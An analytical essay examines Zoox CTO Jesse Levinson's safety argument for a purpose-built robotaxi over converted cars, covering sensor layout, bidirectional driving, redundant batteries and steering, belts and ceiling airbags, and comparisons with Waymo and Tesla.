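# Jesse Levinson's Safety Case for a Purpose-Built Robotaxi

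## Levinson's argument against converting cars built for human drivers

Jesse Levinson is the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zoox, a California company that Amazon bought in 2020. Zoox builds and runs robotaxis, vehicles that carry paying or invited riders without a human driver. Waymo, the largest American operator, converts production cars designed for human drivers by adding sensors and computers. Zoox's vehicle is purpose-built, meaning it was designed from the start for a computer to drive. Levinson has publicly defended that choice since 2017 for several reasons, including safety. He thinks a car laid out around a driver limits how safe a driverless service can become.

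After Princeton, Levinson earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford under Sebastian Thrun. He developed algorithms for the Stanford car that won $1 million in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for self-driving cars, according to the Computer History Museum's short biography *Jesse Levinson*. He founded Zoox in 2014 with Tim Kentley-Klay, who had run animation studios in Melbourne and brought the idea of an entirely new kind of vehicle. Levinson's first reaction, he recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone [Entire Talk]* (2017), was "this is probably nuts". The resulting vehicle, unveiled in 2020, is 12 feet long and seats four people on two facing benches, according to Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era*. It has a motor at each end, four-wheel steering, and no steering wheel or pedals. It is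 bidirectional, meaning that it drives equally well with either end in front.

### The premises

Levinson's argument is scattered over nearly a decade of talks and interviews. Put in order, it has five premises.

1. **Carmakers chose the shape and parts of an ordinary car for a human driver.** At a Fortune conference in December 2025, as Rogelberg (2025), in *Amazon’s ride-hailing exec wants to ‘move people around’ in robotaxis*, reported, Levinson said this of the last 100 years of car design: "All the choices, their shape, their architecture, what components they have in them".
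2. **The driver is also the backup when a part fails.** Levinson leaves this one mostly implicit. It is the natural reading of his remark, in Stanford eCorner's *Innovation By Vertical Integration* (2017), that today's cars are not "designed to be necessarily safe when a whole bunch of components might fail". A carmaker can live with that because somebody in the front seat can brake harder or steer to the curb.
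3. **Removing the driver removes the backup.** A driver-assistance system may work only some of the time, Levinson told the HumanX conference in March 2025, "But if there's no driver, it has to work", in the words that PYMNTS's *Zoox CTO* quoted. The vehicle itself then has to be fail-operational, or able to keep working well enough to stay safe after a part fails.
4. **Added equipment cannot fully make up for the loss.** In a 2021 interview with the technology news site GeekWire, Levinson said that doing robotaxis well took a new vehicle platform, which nobody could get by "slapping some sensors on the roof and putting a computer in the trunk".
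5. **A company that controls the whole vehicle can validate it as one system.** The makers of a safety-critical system, he said in the same interview, need to "own the entire stack and be able to certify and validate it". The stack is everything from the steering motor up to the driving software.

Two sharper criticisms of retrofitted cars from the 2017 Stanford event are probably not Levinson's. One speaker made fun of developers who fit cars with "what I call roof racks" and said that the structure of a car suits human vision. The transcript leaves most speakers unlabeled, but this remark falls in a run of answers that ends when the interviewer turns to "Jesse as the CTO", so it is most likely Kentley-Klay's. In Stanford eCorner's *Making a Dent in the Market* (2017), a speaker says "good luck to you" to anyone who expects robotaxi mileage from a retrofit. That remark comes straight after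 the words "As Jesse mentioned", so the speaker was not Levinson. Levinson's statements that day were milder. He described what existing cars lack but did not say that converting them was hopeless.

Levinson used the iPhone to illustrate the value of controlling every part of a product. He pointed out that Apple did not write a new operating system and load it onto a Motorola Razr, or build a new handset to run Windows Mobile. He thought the fit between hardware, software and user experience mattered even more in a driverless vehicle. The comparison is a reasonable account of how to make a product people want, but it is weak evidence about safety, because the iPhone's success does not show how often an integrated device fails compared with one assembled from several companies' work.

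His position has since hardened. The fullest recent version is in a Zoox video from June 2026, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Inside The Ride* (2026). The transcript names the speaker as "Tim Klay", which is almost certainly wrong, because the speaker talks as a founder who still works at Zoox, while according to the same page Kentley-Klay demonstrated a driving system from his own company, Hyperlabs, a month later. Assuming the speaker is Levinson, he now says outright that Zoox can do things "that a retrofitted car can't".

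### 100,000 miles a year

Levinson's most concrete example in 2017 was endurance. He said cars are not built to drive 100,000 miles a year for four years, or 400,000 miles in total. Kentley-Klay attributed that mileage to operating 16 hours a day, 365 days a year. Over those 5,840 hours, 100,000 miles a year works out to an average of about 17 miles an hour, and Kentley-Klay's upper figure of 130,000 miles works out to about 22. Both speeds are believable for a vehicle used in city traffic.

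A private car moves for about 4% of the day, a figure both founders have used. That is 58 minutes a day, or 350 hours a year. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, which allows for some highway driving, the car covers roughly 10,500 miles a year. The robotaxi would drive nearly ten times as far each year, and the private car would need about 38 years to cover the robotaxi's 400,000 miles.

The connection to safety is less obvious. People normally measure crash risk per mile, and a part that fails at random once in a million miles is no more dangerous per mile in a heavily used vehicle than in a lightly used one. Wear does matter, because a steering joint that the manufacturer tested for 150,000 miles may start failing more often well before 400,000. But a fleet owner can inspect and replace the joint on a schedule, as taxi companies have always done. A part designed for the longer life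 would reduce the cost of that maintenance.

The example is stronger when combined with the fact that a robotaxi has no driver. Suppose, hypothetically, that a steering fault occurs once in a million miles. The owner of one private car would expect to wait 95 years for it. An operator with 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would expect 100 such faults annually, with no driver to respond to any of them. At that scale, it is very valuable for a vehicle to stay safe when the fault occurs. But the same calculation applies to a fleet of converted cars, so it supports putting backup systems in either kind of vehicle.

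Zoox has not yet driven its robotaxis far enough to test the 400,000-mile life. In August 2026, Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that the company had driven more than 3 million miles on public roads and built a little more than 100 robotaxis, an average of around 30,000 miles each.

### Comfort, cost and the environment

Levinson usually gives other reasons along with safety. At the Fortune event he spoke at least as warmly about comfort, saying that riders have more space and that a trip with friends is "dramatically more social" because they face each other. He also cited cost to GeekWire, saying that Zoox could make design trade-offs to suit a city fleet instead of a car sold to consumers. His environmental reason was that American families own 2.1 cars each, and shared electric vehicles would let them own fewer, which would reduce the number of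 cars and batteries built.

These reasons do not all favor a purpose-built vehicle. The environmental benefit comes from sharing, so a shared fleet of converted electric cars would deliver it too. Comfort does favor a new body, but that body also creates a safety problem that ordinary cars don't have, because half of the riders face backward and Zoox had to develop new airbags for the cabin. On cost, Levinson concedes in the 2026 video that the Zoox route "took longer, took more money" and expects better economics only at the end of it.

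In the video, Levinson justifies the size of the 133-kilowatt-hour battery on economic grounds, because it means fewer trips to the charger and slower wear. Rogelberg reports that he also counts long battery life as a safety feature, because it makes riders more likely to reach their destination after a component malfunctions.

Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, emphasizes customer experience more than Levinson does. Asked on the podcast Masters of Scale in 2026 why Zoox had not retrofitted existing cars, she first said "it's really about the customer experience" and then discussed safety.

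Levinson's safety case is based on a few physical features. The best known are sensors at the corners of the body and duplicates of the main systems. In the 2026 video, he adds precise steering. He says the best algorithms typically keep a regular car within 5 to 10 centimeters of its intended path, while the Zoox vehicle stays within 5 millimeters to 1 centimeter. This precision comes from special firmware on the steering rack and a separate rack for each axle, which lets the computer control both ends independently.

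This is his clearest example of something a converted car "cannot" do, but it is only partly convincing. A supplier could also write better firmware for a converted car. The second rack is harder to add, although some production cars already steer with their rear wheels. Levinson says the precision is usually unnecessary and matters in a very narrow gap or an emergency. He gives no figure for crashes it has prevented. A wrong prediction of a cyclist's path can easily be off by more than a meter.

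### How much the premises prove

All five premises could be true and a converted car could still be as safe as a Zoox. A car that wasn't designed to survive a steering failure might still be modified to survive one. The premises do show that conversion takes extra engineering: a second way to brake and steer, a second source of power, and sensors mounted wherever the existing body leaves room. To show that a converted car cannot be as safe, Levinson would have to identify a hazard that no added part can reduce to the level of a purpose-built vehicle, and then show that the hazard causes enough harm to matter.

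Levinson's own account of how Zoox builds its cars makes the gap look narrower. In 2017 he said that the company buys computers and sensors off the shelf where it can, and that it mostly uses what suppliers already have for batteries, motors and steering columns. The architecture was new. But a big enough customer can negotiate the architecture too. Waymo buys cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai, and a company that orders in bulk can ask the factory for a second steering motor before the car is finished.

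A purpose-built body may also add little safety compared with the automated driving system (the sensors, computers and software that do the driving). At Stanford in 2017, a speaker who must be Levinson, since Kentley-Klay interrupts him, said that human error causes 96% of accidents and that software could remove around 95% just by paying attention and "not doing stupid things". If so, most of the safety gain comes from the driving system, which a converted car has too, and a purpose-built body could only reduce the remaining accidents. Levinson could reasonably reply that those figures come from cars with human drivers, who often prevent a failing part from causing a crash, so the failure never appears in the accident records. Without those drivers, mechanical failures should cause a larger share of accidents, though nobody can tell from the old statistics how much larger.

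The purpose-built design has its clearest disadvantage in the premise about validation. Validation here means building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Levinson called it "the biggest technical challenge" in a June 2025 talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on autonomous vehicle safety*. Designing its own hardware does help Zoox build that case. Qi Hommes, Zoox's vice president in charge of system design, explained in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that the company adds up the risk from hardware, software and operations into one total, and a company that designed the hardware is well placed to know how it fails.

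A vehicle without manual controls cannot have a safety driver. Waymo drove millions of supervised miles before it removed the safety driver. Zoox could not do that in its robotaxi, and Hommes said it had to take "a more analytical simulation, data-based approach". Levinson told the HumanX audience that many good engineers at Zoox had wanted to keep a wheel and pedals until the software rarely needed help, an idea he compared to a "comfort blanket". Keeping the controls would also have let Zoox collect evidence in the actual vehicle.

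Zoox instead develops its software on test vehicles that people can take over (Toyota Highlanders in 2017) and then moves it to the robotaxi. The company therefore relies on converted cars for some of its evidence, and it has to argue separately that what it learned in a Toyota holds for a vehicle with different steering, brakes and sensor positions. By August 2026 Hommes thought that 3 million miles in the robotaxi had given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. The difference between the two approaches may well shrink as the miles build up, but it was easier to start with a converted car.

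### Tesla and the Cybercab

Tesla appears to meet many of Levinson's conditions, so it is a useful test of what he believes. It designs its own cars and writes its own driving software. In October 2024 it unveiled the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and Axios describes the integrated approach behind it as similar to Zoox's.

"The fundamental issue is they don't have technology that works", Levinson said of Tesla at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that month, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk snaps at Zoox co-founder over critical Tesla FSD comments* (2024). He was distinguishing a driver-assistance system, which drives well most of the time, from a system that needs no driver. Levinson owns a Tesla, and Business Insider's *Tesla's self-driving mode is 'a bit stressful' to use* (2024) reports that he finds its system usually does the right thing, which lulls him into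 complacency before it does the wrong thing.

Levinson's technical complaint was about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Zoox combines cameras with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Levinson said nobody could yet "take cameras, feed them into a computer, and drive as safely as a human", and that a robotaxi needed "significantly more hardware" than Tesla was installing. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded angrily (Landymore, 2024, *Elon Musk Rages at Self-Driving CEO*). Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, had addressed the issue more usefully a month earlier. He said that Tesla does use lidar, but only to gather data and train the software, and that leaving it off the cars people drive makes the system much easier to scale. Levinson is a competitor of Tesla, and he was judging the technology of 2024.

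Even so, the criticism shows that he does not think a purpose-built body or owning the whole stack is sufficient. It does not support his case against conversion, because everything he said against Tesla in 2024 concerned sensing and software. The criticism does not apply to a converted car with plenty of lidar and radar, such as Waymo's.

Levinson has since tried to distinguish Zoox from its rivals in a different way. According to Rogelberg, he suggested in December 2025 that Zoox differs from Waymo and even from the Cybercab because its vehicle was never designed to have a driver, which is odd because the Cybercab has no place for one either. He is clearer in the 2026 video, where he says that some companies talk about removing the wheel or the pedals, but that everyone else "basically started with a car". He sees no rival building a new platform in which every part exists for the robotaxi.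 He can therefore still count a vehicle without a steering wheel as a car. The distinction is coherent, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on where the sensors sit and what keeps working after a part breaks.

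## Sensors, two-way driving and backup systems

Levinson told GeekWire in 2021 that the Zoox vehicle has cameras, radar and lidar at each of its top four corners, with each corner covering 270 degrees. He called the layout "really important for solving the AI problem", presumably meaning the software's task of working out what is around the vehicle. In *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles from the Wheels Up* (2022), Eric Chu, who oversaw strategic data analysis at Zoox, also listed long-wave infrared sensors. He said Zoox could put the sensor pods wherever it liked because it had designed the body too.

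The sensor types compensate for one another's weaknesses. Cameras capture the color and fine detail needed to read traffic lights and road signs, but they do badly in glare or with dirt on the lens. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance accurately by day or night, though heavy rain and road spray interfere with it. Radar gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and works well in fog and snow. Infrared sensors detect heat, which helps them pick up pedestrians on dark streets. Zoox is not unusual in combining cameras, lidar and radar, which Waymo (2026) describes similarly in an account of its own cars.

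Mixing sensor types and placing sensors at all four corners protect against different problems. Fog weakens the cameras at every corner at once, but the radars keep working. A flying stone or a broken cable can knock out every sensor at one corner, leaving those at the other three to compensate.

### How much the corners overlap

If the vehicle is idealised as a rectangle viewed from above, and nothing else blocks the view, each corner is blind only in the quarter-circle that the body fills, which leaves it a 270-degree view. The four overlapping views add up to 1,080 degrees, or three full circles. The number of corners that cover a particular object depends on where it is.

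| Position of the object | Corners with a view | After losing any one corner |
|---|---|---|
| Far away, in almost any direction | 3 | At least 2 |
| Close beside the middle of a side | 2 | At least 1 |
| Straight ahead, within the vehicle's own width | 2 | At least 1 |

In the last row, the two-meter-wide strip at 150 meters takes up less than one degree of the horizon, but on a straight road it is the middle of the vehicle's own lane.

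In this model, two diagonally opposite corners would be enough to cover everything around the vehicle. Losing both front corners would leave the strip directly ahead uncovered. Chu said that the real vehicle can lose a pod, still perceive its surroundings in full and continue to drive safely. The geometry supports the claim about coverage, but safety also depends on how well the software works without a second view to check the first against, and on whether a parked truck blocks the remaining view.

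A single sensor in the middle of a roof could not see the ground close to the vehicle, because the roof would block its downward view. On a box about the size of a Zoox, 3.6 meters long, 1.9 meters high and an assumed 1.8 meters wide, a sensor 30 centimeters above the center of the roof would see the ground no closer than 5.7 meters from the side (1.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.3) and 11.4 meters from the front. A child one meter tall could stand 2.5 meters from the side and be completely hidden. Raising the sensor to 60 centimeters above the roof would halve the blind distances. A corner sensor has no roof beyond it on its two outer sides, so in the ideal case it can see straight down the side of the body.

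Sensors at the front corners also see around obstacles earlier. If a building hides a cross street, a sensor at the front of the same vehicle clears the building's edge 1.8 meters sooner than one in the middle of the roof, or 0.8 seconds sooner at 5 miles an hour. Evans made the point more loosely on Masters of Scale (2026), saying the sensor layout lets Zoox "see things, including occluded things".

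These are good reasons to put sensors at the edges of a vehicle, but weaker reasons to design a new one, since a company can also mount them at the edges of a converted car.

### Driving either way

The lights at each end of the vehicle can show white or red, so the headlights and tail lights switch ends when it changes direction. Zoox's brochure *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) lists a top speed of 75 mph in both directions.

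A Zoox can pull into a driveway, stop, switch its lights and leave with the other end in front, whereas an ordinary car that pulls in nose-first has to back out. Amazon described this at the launch as changing direction "without the need to reverse". At a dead end, this avoids the need for a three-point turn, during which a car sits across the road with its side exposed to traffic.

Mark Rosekind, Zoox's safety chief and a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, went further. In Siemens' podcast interview *Zoox's Journey to Safety with Mark R. Rosekind*, he said "we won't ever have to make u-turns or three-point turns". He was wrong about U-turns. If a Zoox reversed direction on a two-way street without changing lanes, it would be driving against traffic, so it still has to cross to the other side. The brochure lists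 "tricky U-turns" among the maneuvers the vehicle is good at. Zoox (2021), in a safety report that opens with a letter from Levinson and Evans, claimed only that the design reduces the need for such turns.

Two-way driving could prevent some low-speed crashes, such as backing into a pedestrian in a driveway or getting hit halfway through a three-point turn. People back into things largely because they have a poor view behind them. A converted car with sensors all around doesn't have that problem, so Waymo already gets most of this benefit. Two-way driving has two smaller advantages over such a car. Pedestrians see headlights on a vehicle coming toward them and don't have to notice a reversing light. The vehicle also handles equally well in both directions, while an ordinary car is hard to control in reverse except at low speeds.

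The wheels at both ends steer. When they turn in opposite directions, the vehicle turns more tightly. In the simplest geometric model, turning the rear wheels by the same angle as the front ones halves the turning radius. When they turn in the same direction, the vehicle shifts sideways without changing the direction it faces, which a car that steers only at the front cannot do. According to Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety*, the Zoox can move sideways into curbside spaces that ordinary cars can't get into. That could prevent scrapes in narrow streets, and it lets riders get out at the curb instead of in a bike lane.

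The 2021 safety report also claims that the vehicle can steer each of its four wheels individually. This seems to conflict with Levinson's description of one steering rack per axle, because a rack normally turns both of its wheels together.

### No steering wheel or pedals

Taking out the driver's controls frees up a lot of room in a short vehicle. Rosekind, who is 6 feet 4, told the podcast that he had sat in the cabin with people about his height and their knees didn't touch. Taking out the controls also removes parts that could break or injure someone in a crash, such as the steering column.

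The clearest safety gain is that no rider can take over by mistake. In 2012 Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, tested a freeway system that drove itself but needed a human to step in at short notice. Waymo (2020) reported that the testers trusted the system too much and didn't watch the road closely enough to take control safely. A robotaxi passenger would be even less prepared. Waymo's cars still have a wheel and pedals, and the company tells riders not to touch them if the car stops or has a problem, according to Fox News. Most people will obey, but a drunk or frightened passenger might not.

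The drawback is that nobody on board can drive the vehicle away. If a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station and its computers wouldn't restart, a trained worker could drive a Waymo off in manual mode, but a Zoox would need a tow unless someone could get its own systems working again. Zoox's remote staff can look at what the sensors show and suggest another path, and EVMagz reports that the vehicle has three cellular modems to keep that connection working. But the staff only give guidance, so they can't move a vehicle that is unable to drive itself.

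The missing controls also make testing and legal approval harder. Their main consequence for the design is that the backup systems have to be very good.

### What happens when a battery fails

The safety report distinguishes fail-safe systems, which do no harm when something breaks but may stop working, from fail-operational ones, which keep working. A vehicle that stops in a tunnel after a fault might count as fail-safe, while one that drives on to the exit is fail-operational. Zoox says it aims to be fail-operational "as much as possible" and to have no single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone disables a function the vehicle needs.

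The vehicle has two high-voltage batteries, one under each bench. If one battery fails, the response goes roughly like this:

1. **Detection.** A monitoring system, which Zoox calls the robot monitor, picks up the fault. It tracks the condition of hardware and software across the whole vehicle.
2. **Isolation.** The bad battery disconnects itself from the rest of the system. Otherwise a short circuit could drag down the good one.
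3. **Takeover.** The two batteries normally run in parallel, so the second is already supplying power and nothing has to start up. It now feeds both motors and, through converters that lower the voltage, the steering and brakes.
4. **Continued driving.** The vehicle finishes the trip or plans another route, and then returns to base for repair.
5. **A safe stop if more goes wrong.** If the second battery or both converters fail too, two 12-volt battery packs provide enough power to pull over, turn on the hazard lights and open the doors. With both main batteries gone, the vehicle would presumably have to coast to the curb.

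Similarly, if the steering fails at one end of the vehicle, the other end steers. Either of two electronic units can control the brakes alone, and a parking brake on a separate system can stop the vehicle in an emergency. Two more control units can each coordinate steering and speed. They have separate power and constantly check each other.

Zoox also wired the vehicle so that either battery can run either motor. If each battery and each motor had a hypothetical, independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing over some period, a vehicle with one battery and one motor would lose its drive about 1 time in 500. Two separate battery-and-motor pairs would cut that to about 4 in a million. Cross-wiring would cut it to about 2 in a million, because the vehicle could also survive losing the battery at one end and the motor at the other.

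So the first duplicate brings nearly all of the improvement, but the gain is that large only if the failures are independent. Deep water or a firmware bug could disable both batteries at once. Identical parts are especially likely to fail together because they have the same design flaws.

A vehicle that drives equally well in both directions needs full steering and lights at each end anyway, and a motor at each end suits the same symmetrical design. Normal driving uses both sets of these duplicates, so a fault in one shows up quickly, whereas an idle spare can stay broken for months unnoticed.

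When a sensor has a fault, a Zoox first tries to clean it. The vehicle can also slow down or stop. Its symmetry also gives it an unusual option, driving only in the direction where the fault matters less. In the idealised calculation, losing the sensors at both front corners left a blind strip directly ahead, which a Zoox could in principle put behind it by driving the other way.

Levinson fairly describes a large battery as a safety feature, but its size matters less than its division into two. A full charge lasts 16 hours, according to Axios. With 10% of the charge left and one half of the battery dead, the vehicle could still drive for about 48 minutes. In the same situation, a battery half as big, also split in two, would last about 24 minutes, still plenty of time to finish most city trips or find a good place to stop.

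### The 2026 production version

In late June 2026, Zoox introduced the version of its robotaxi that it plans to mass-produce (Moon, 2026, *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*). Most of the reported changes are to the cabin, which has more cushioning and lighter colors that make a forgotten phone easier to spot. *Zoox Refreshes Its Robotaxi Ahead of Commercial Launch* (Park, 2026) also describes a better microphone and speakers for talking to remote support staff. These modestly improve safety, since riders can't take control of the vehicle.

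The main exterior change is to the reflectors, which now rotate to a new position and color when the two-way vehicle switches direction, according to *Zoox unveils production-ready robotaxi for U.S. expansion* (Oitzman, 2026). A lamp can change color electronically, but a reflector has no light of its own, so changing its color requires a moving part that an ordinary car doesn't need.

Oitzman also reports that Zoox plans to build 100 vehicles a week in Hayward, California, about as many as are in its existing fleet.

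### How much of this Waymo has too

Waymo's sixth-generation hardware has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views all around the vehicle, according to Waymo (2024), so Levinson's caricature of a retrofit as some sensors on the roof and a computer in the trunk doesn't describe it well. Waymo gives the sensors' range as up to 500 meters, against Zoox's "over 150m", but Zoox's figure is for all directions and Waymo's may be for its best sensor. Short-range lidars cover the area close to the car that a roof sensor can't see. An earlier generation already had side-mounted cameras that could see around a truck in front (Waymo, 2020).

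Converting an existing car takes extra work. Waymo (2020) explained that its engineers have to place and shape the sensor housings carefully so that they don't block one another. But they have evidently achieved complete coverage on an existing body.

Waymo also has backups for the same basic functions:

| | Zoox | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Separate steering at each end | Second motor with its own controller and power supply |
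| Brakes | Two control units and a separate parking brake | Full second braking system |
| Power | Two main batteries and two 12-volt packs | Two independent sources for critical systems |
| Computing | Two control units that check each other | Two computers running in parallel |
| Manual controls | None | Steering wheel and pedals |

The steering, brake and power entries for Waymo come from its 2020 safety report, which covered modified Chrysler Pacifica minivans. In August 2026, Fox News described the same backups as part of Waymo's current safety documentation. The computing has improved since 2020, when the second computer was there to stop the car safely. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computers that normally share the work, either of which can take over from the other.

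Fiat Chrysler sold Waymo minivans already modified for self-driving, and Waymo now works with carmakers so that new vehicles arrive ready for its equipment. A large customer can therefore negotiate for much of the architecture Levinson wants.

Zoox still has a few advantages over Waymo, and the most substantial may be its steering. Waymo's second steering motor protects against an electrical or motor failure, but it might not help if the rack that both motors turn jammed. A Zoox could still steer with the wheels at its other end, provided the jammed wheels were close to straight. It can also drive away from a problem in either direction without losing speed or control, and it has no steering wheel for a rider to grab. All of these advantages matter in rare situations. Zoox's corner pods are neater than Waymo's scattered sensors, but the published specifications don't clearly show that they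 give better coverage.

The two companies' vehicles are also becoming more alike. Most of Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles are still converted Jaguar I-Paces, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). Its newest model, the Ojai, is harder to classify. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) describes it as designed specifically for robotaxi use, while InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* calls it a heavily modified version of an electric vehicle from the Chinese brand Zeekr.

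The Ojai still has a steering wheel, so it isn't strictly purpose-built, but the wheel is removable, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. When Waymo (2021) announced its partnership with Zeekr, it said riders would one day have a cabin with no steering wheel or pedals.

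## Seats and airbags for riders who face each other

Good sensors and backup systems can prevent many crashes, but another driver can still run a red light and hit a Zoox. Carmakers concentrate crash protection on the front seats, which people use most, and store the main airbags in the steering wheel and dashboard. The dashboard also gives an inflated airbag something firm to push against. A Zoox has no steering wheel or dashboard, and it can drive with either end in front. Its two benches face each other, a layout known as carriage seating, so half of its seats always face backward.

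### Two riders in the same crash

If a Zoox hits a wall head-on at 35 mph, the vehicle stops in less than a tenth of a second, and the riders keep moving toward the wall until something stops them.

Riders on the rear bench face forward. The seat belt catches them across the chest and hips, but it doesn't hold the head, which swings forward and bends the neck. If the lap belt slips above the hip bones, the body can slide under it, and the belt digs into the soft abdomen.

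Riders on the front bench face away from the wall, so the crash presses them into the seat back. This spreads the force over the back and pelvis, while the head restraint supports the head. If the seat back isn't strong enough and gives way, a rider can slide up it until their head is above the restraint. These riders are also closest to the wall, so crumpling metal would reach them first.

If the front of the vehicle crushes by 40 centimeters and the belt and airbag let a forward-facing rider travel another 30, the rider's average deceleration is about 18 g, or 18 times the acceleration of gravity. In the same crash, a seat back might give by only 10 centimeters, so a backward-facing rider averages about 25 g. But if the seat back touches four times as much of the body as the belt does, the pressure on the backward-facing rider is about a third of that on the forward-facing rider.

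When another car hits the Zoox from behind, the forward-facing riders press into their seat backs and the backward-facing ones move toward the middle of the cabin, the reverse of what happens in a frontal crash. Each bench therefore has to protect riders whether they are pushed into their seats or away from them. A rider can't avoid facing backward by choosing a particular bench, because the direction of travel may change during a trip, according to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025).

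The riders could also hit one another. In the head-on crash, those on the rear bench move toward the middle just before those opposite rebound from their seat backs, so their heads or knees might collide. An unbelted rider or a laptop on the rear bench would cross the cabin at up to the vehicle's speed before the crash. The manual warns riders not to carry laptops on their laps.

### Belts that tighten early

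A Zoox will not start a trip until everyone has buckled up. In its 2021 safety report, Zoox described three checks. A sensor in the seat detects the rider, a switch in the buckle detects whether the belt is fastened, and an infrared camera reads a code on the belt to make sure the rider hasn't tucked the chest strap behind their back. If someone unbuckles during the trip, remote staff get an alert and remind the rider to buckle up, and they may end the ride.

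The federal rules for ordinary cars are weaker. In early 2025 NHTSA finalized a rule requiring belt warnings for rear seats from September 2027, but it has since eased the burden on manufacturers, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Passengers can also ignore the warnings.

According to Zoox's safety report, about 90% of Americans wear seat belts, and belts roughly halve the risk of serious injury or death in the front seats. If both figures applied to robotaxi riders, getting the other 10% to wear belts would cut deaths by about 9%. In ordinary cars the reduction would be closer to a quarter, because more than half of the people killed were unbelted. But many of them were probably also in worse crashes because somebody was drunk or speeding, and a robotaxi passenger's habits don't affect how the vehicle drives.

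The belts also tighten before a crash. When the automated driving system takes emergency action, a motor pulls in the slack and holds the rider snugly for up to 20 seconds. The motor releases the tension if the vehicle avoids the crash, and small explosive charges can tighten the belt further if it doesn't. Removing slack is useful in a cabin where some riders move toward one another, because a belt can't start to slow a rider until the slack is gone.

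None of this requires a purpose-built vehicle. A converted car with cabin cameras could also be programmed not to start, and its driving system could signal a motorized belt just as early.

### Airbags from the ceiling

An airbag control unit measures the direction and severity of a crash. It selects which airbags to inflate, and when, based on those measurements, the vehicle's direction of travel, which seats are occupied and which belts are fastened. The 2025 manual lists five kinds of airbag.

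| Airbag | Where it inflates | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe curtain | Down from the ceiling in a U shape, one for each driving direction | Side impacts and ejection in a rollover; also supports the frontal airbags |
| Frontal | Down from the ceiling in front of each seat | Injuries to the head, neck and chest |
| Rear | Behind the head restraints | Debris entering the cabin |
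| Seat side | At the side of each seat | Pelvic injuries in a side impact |
| Seat pan | Inside the seat cushion | Sliding forward under the belt |

The robotaxi has no dashboard to support its frontal airbags, so a horseshoe-shaped curtain airbag drops between the two benches and gives them a surface to press against. Without it, a frontal airbag hanging from the ceiling would swing away when a rider hit it. The horseshoe also separates the facing rows and protects riders at the sides, as the curtain airbags above the windows of an ordinary car do. Each frontal airbag has two sections with a pocket between them to support the rider's head and neck.

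The rear airbag mainly helps the riders at the end that gets hit, who have their backs to the damage. The seat pan airbag helps the riders who are moving toward the middle of the vehicle. It raises the front edge of the cushion to keep their hips from sliding forward, and it inflates only under forward-facing riders in a fast frontal crash.

Zoox appears to have changed the system during development. The 2021 report listed separate airbags for the side of the head but no seat pan airbag. By 2025 the company had added a seat pan airbag and said the horseshoe airbag also provided side protection.

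Some of this equipment compensates for the use of a bench. A bench usually hugs the body less than a shaped seat, according to Fast Company Middle East. Stoffel, of the Zoox team, described the task as "designing what looks like a couch" with five-star safety.

### Children and small adults

In most cars a child can sit in the back, away from the dashboard airbag, but every Zoox seat has a frontal airbag. Zoox relies on a weight sensor in each seat to switch the airbag off for a child. The manual warns that children and some very small adults "may or may not" turn it on. An adult who sees the "airbag off" light should sit upright in the center of the seat and, if the light stays on, move to another seat. A small adult who doesn't notice the light could ride with the airbag off.

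Zoox leaves parents to make sure children are properly belted, in a child seat if necessary. It recommends a booster for children aged eight or older who are under 4 feet 9 inches, with a high back for those under 4 feet 1 inch. Waymo requires a car seat or booster for children under eight, and the back seats of its cars have standard anchors for them.

Infants would be a harder problem for carriage seating. Parents normally install an infant seat facing the back of the car, so that in a frontal crash the baby presses into the padded shell. On a backward-facing bench, the same installation would make the baby face forward, and the harness would have to take the load instead. Even if a parent chose the correct bench, the vehicle might later drive with its other end in front.

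### A short body with little room to crumple

An ordinary car has a long hood that collapses in a crash, giving the cabin more distance to stop. At 35 mph, a cabin that stops within 60 centimeters decelerates at an average of about 21 g, while one that stops within 40 centimeters averages about 31 g. The Zoox has very little body beyond its wheels, which helps it turn tightly but leaves less length to collapse.

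Zoox makes up for some of the missing length by using the drive unit, which includes the motor, to absorb energy. Grant (2023) reported in *How crash testing is highlighting passive safety issues around robotaxis* that the vehicle's short overhangs concentrate the force of a crash in a small area, where the drive unit's structure absorbs some of that force. Because the body is symmetrical, engineers can use the same structure to protect both ends. They also have to protect the high-voltage battery under each bench.

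A robotaxi concept from the steel industry suggests that good structural design can make up for at least some of the missing hood. WorldAutoSteel, the automotive group of the World Steel Association, designed the vehicle with facing seats, short overhangs and a top speed of 130 km/h. When only the outer edge of the front hits a barrier, angled beams deflect the vehicle sideways, which reduces the jolt to the riders. The project's technical director said that in every crash the project evaluated, the structure stayed clear of the occupants and the battery. However, the group wants to sell steel, and its vehicle is only a concept.

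Zoox's own tests also covered what happens after the impact. The exterior lights have to stay on, the ventilation has to shut down so that it doesn't draw in fumes, and the doors have to open. Zoox printed rescue instructions on the side airbags, where emergency crews can read them through the window.

### Levinson's five-star claim

When Zoox unveiled the vehicle in December 2020, Levinson said its innovations included an airbag system offering "the equivalent of five-star crash safety protections for all four seats", according to Assembly. This is his strongest claim about crash protection. Such protection would be unusual, because most cars target five stars only for the front seats, according to Zoox's brochure (2025).

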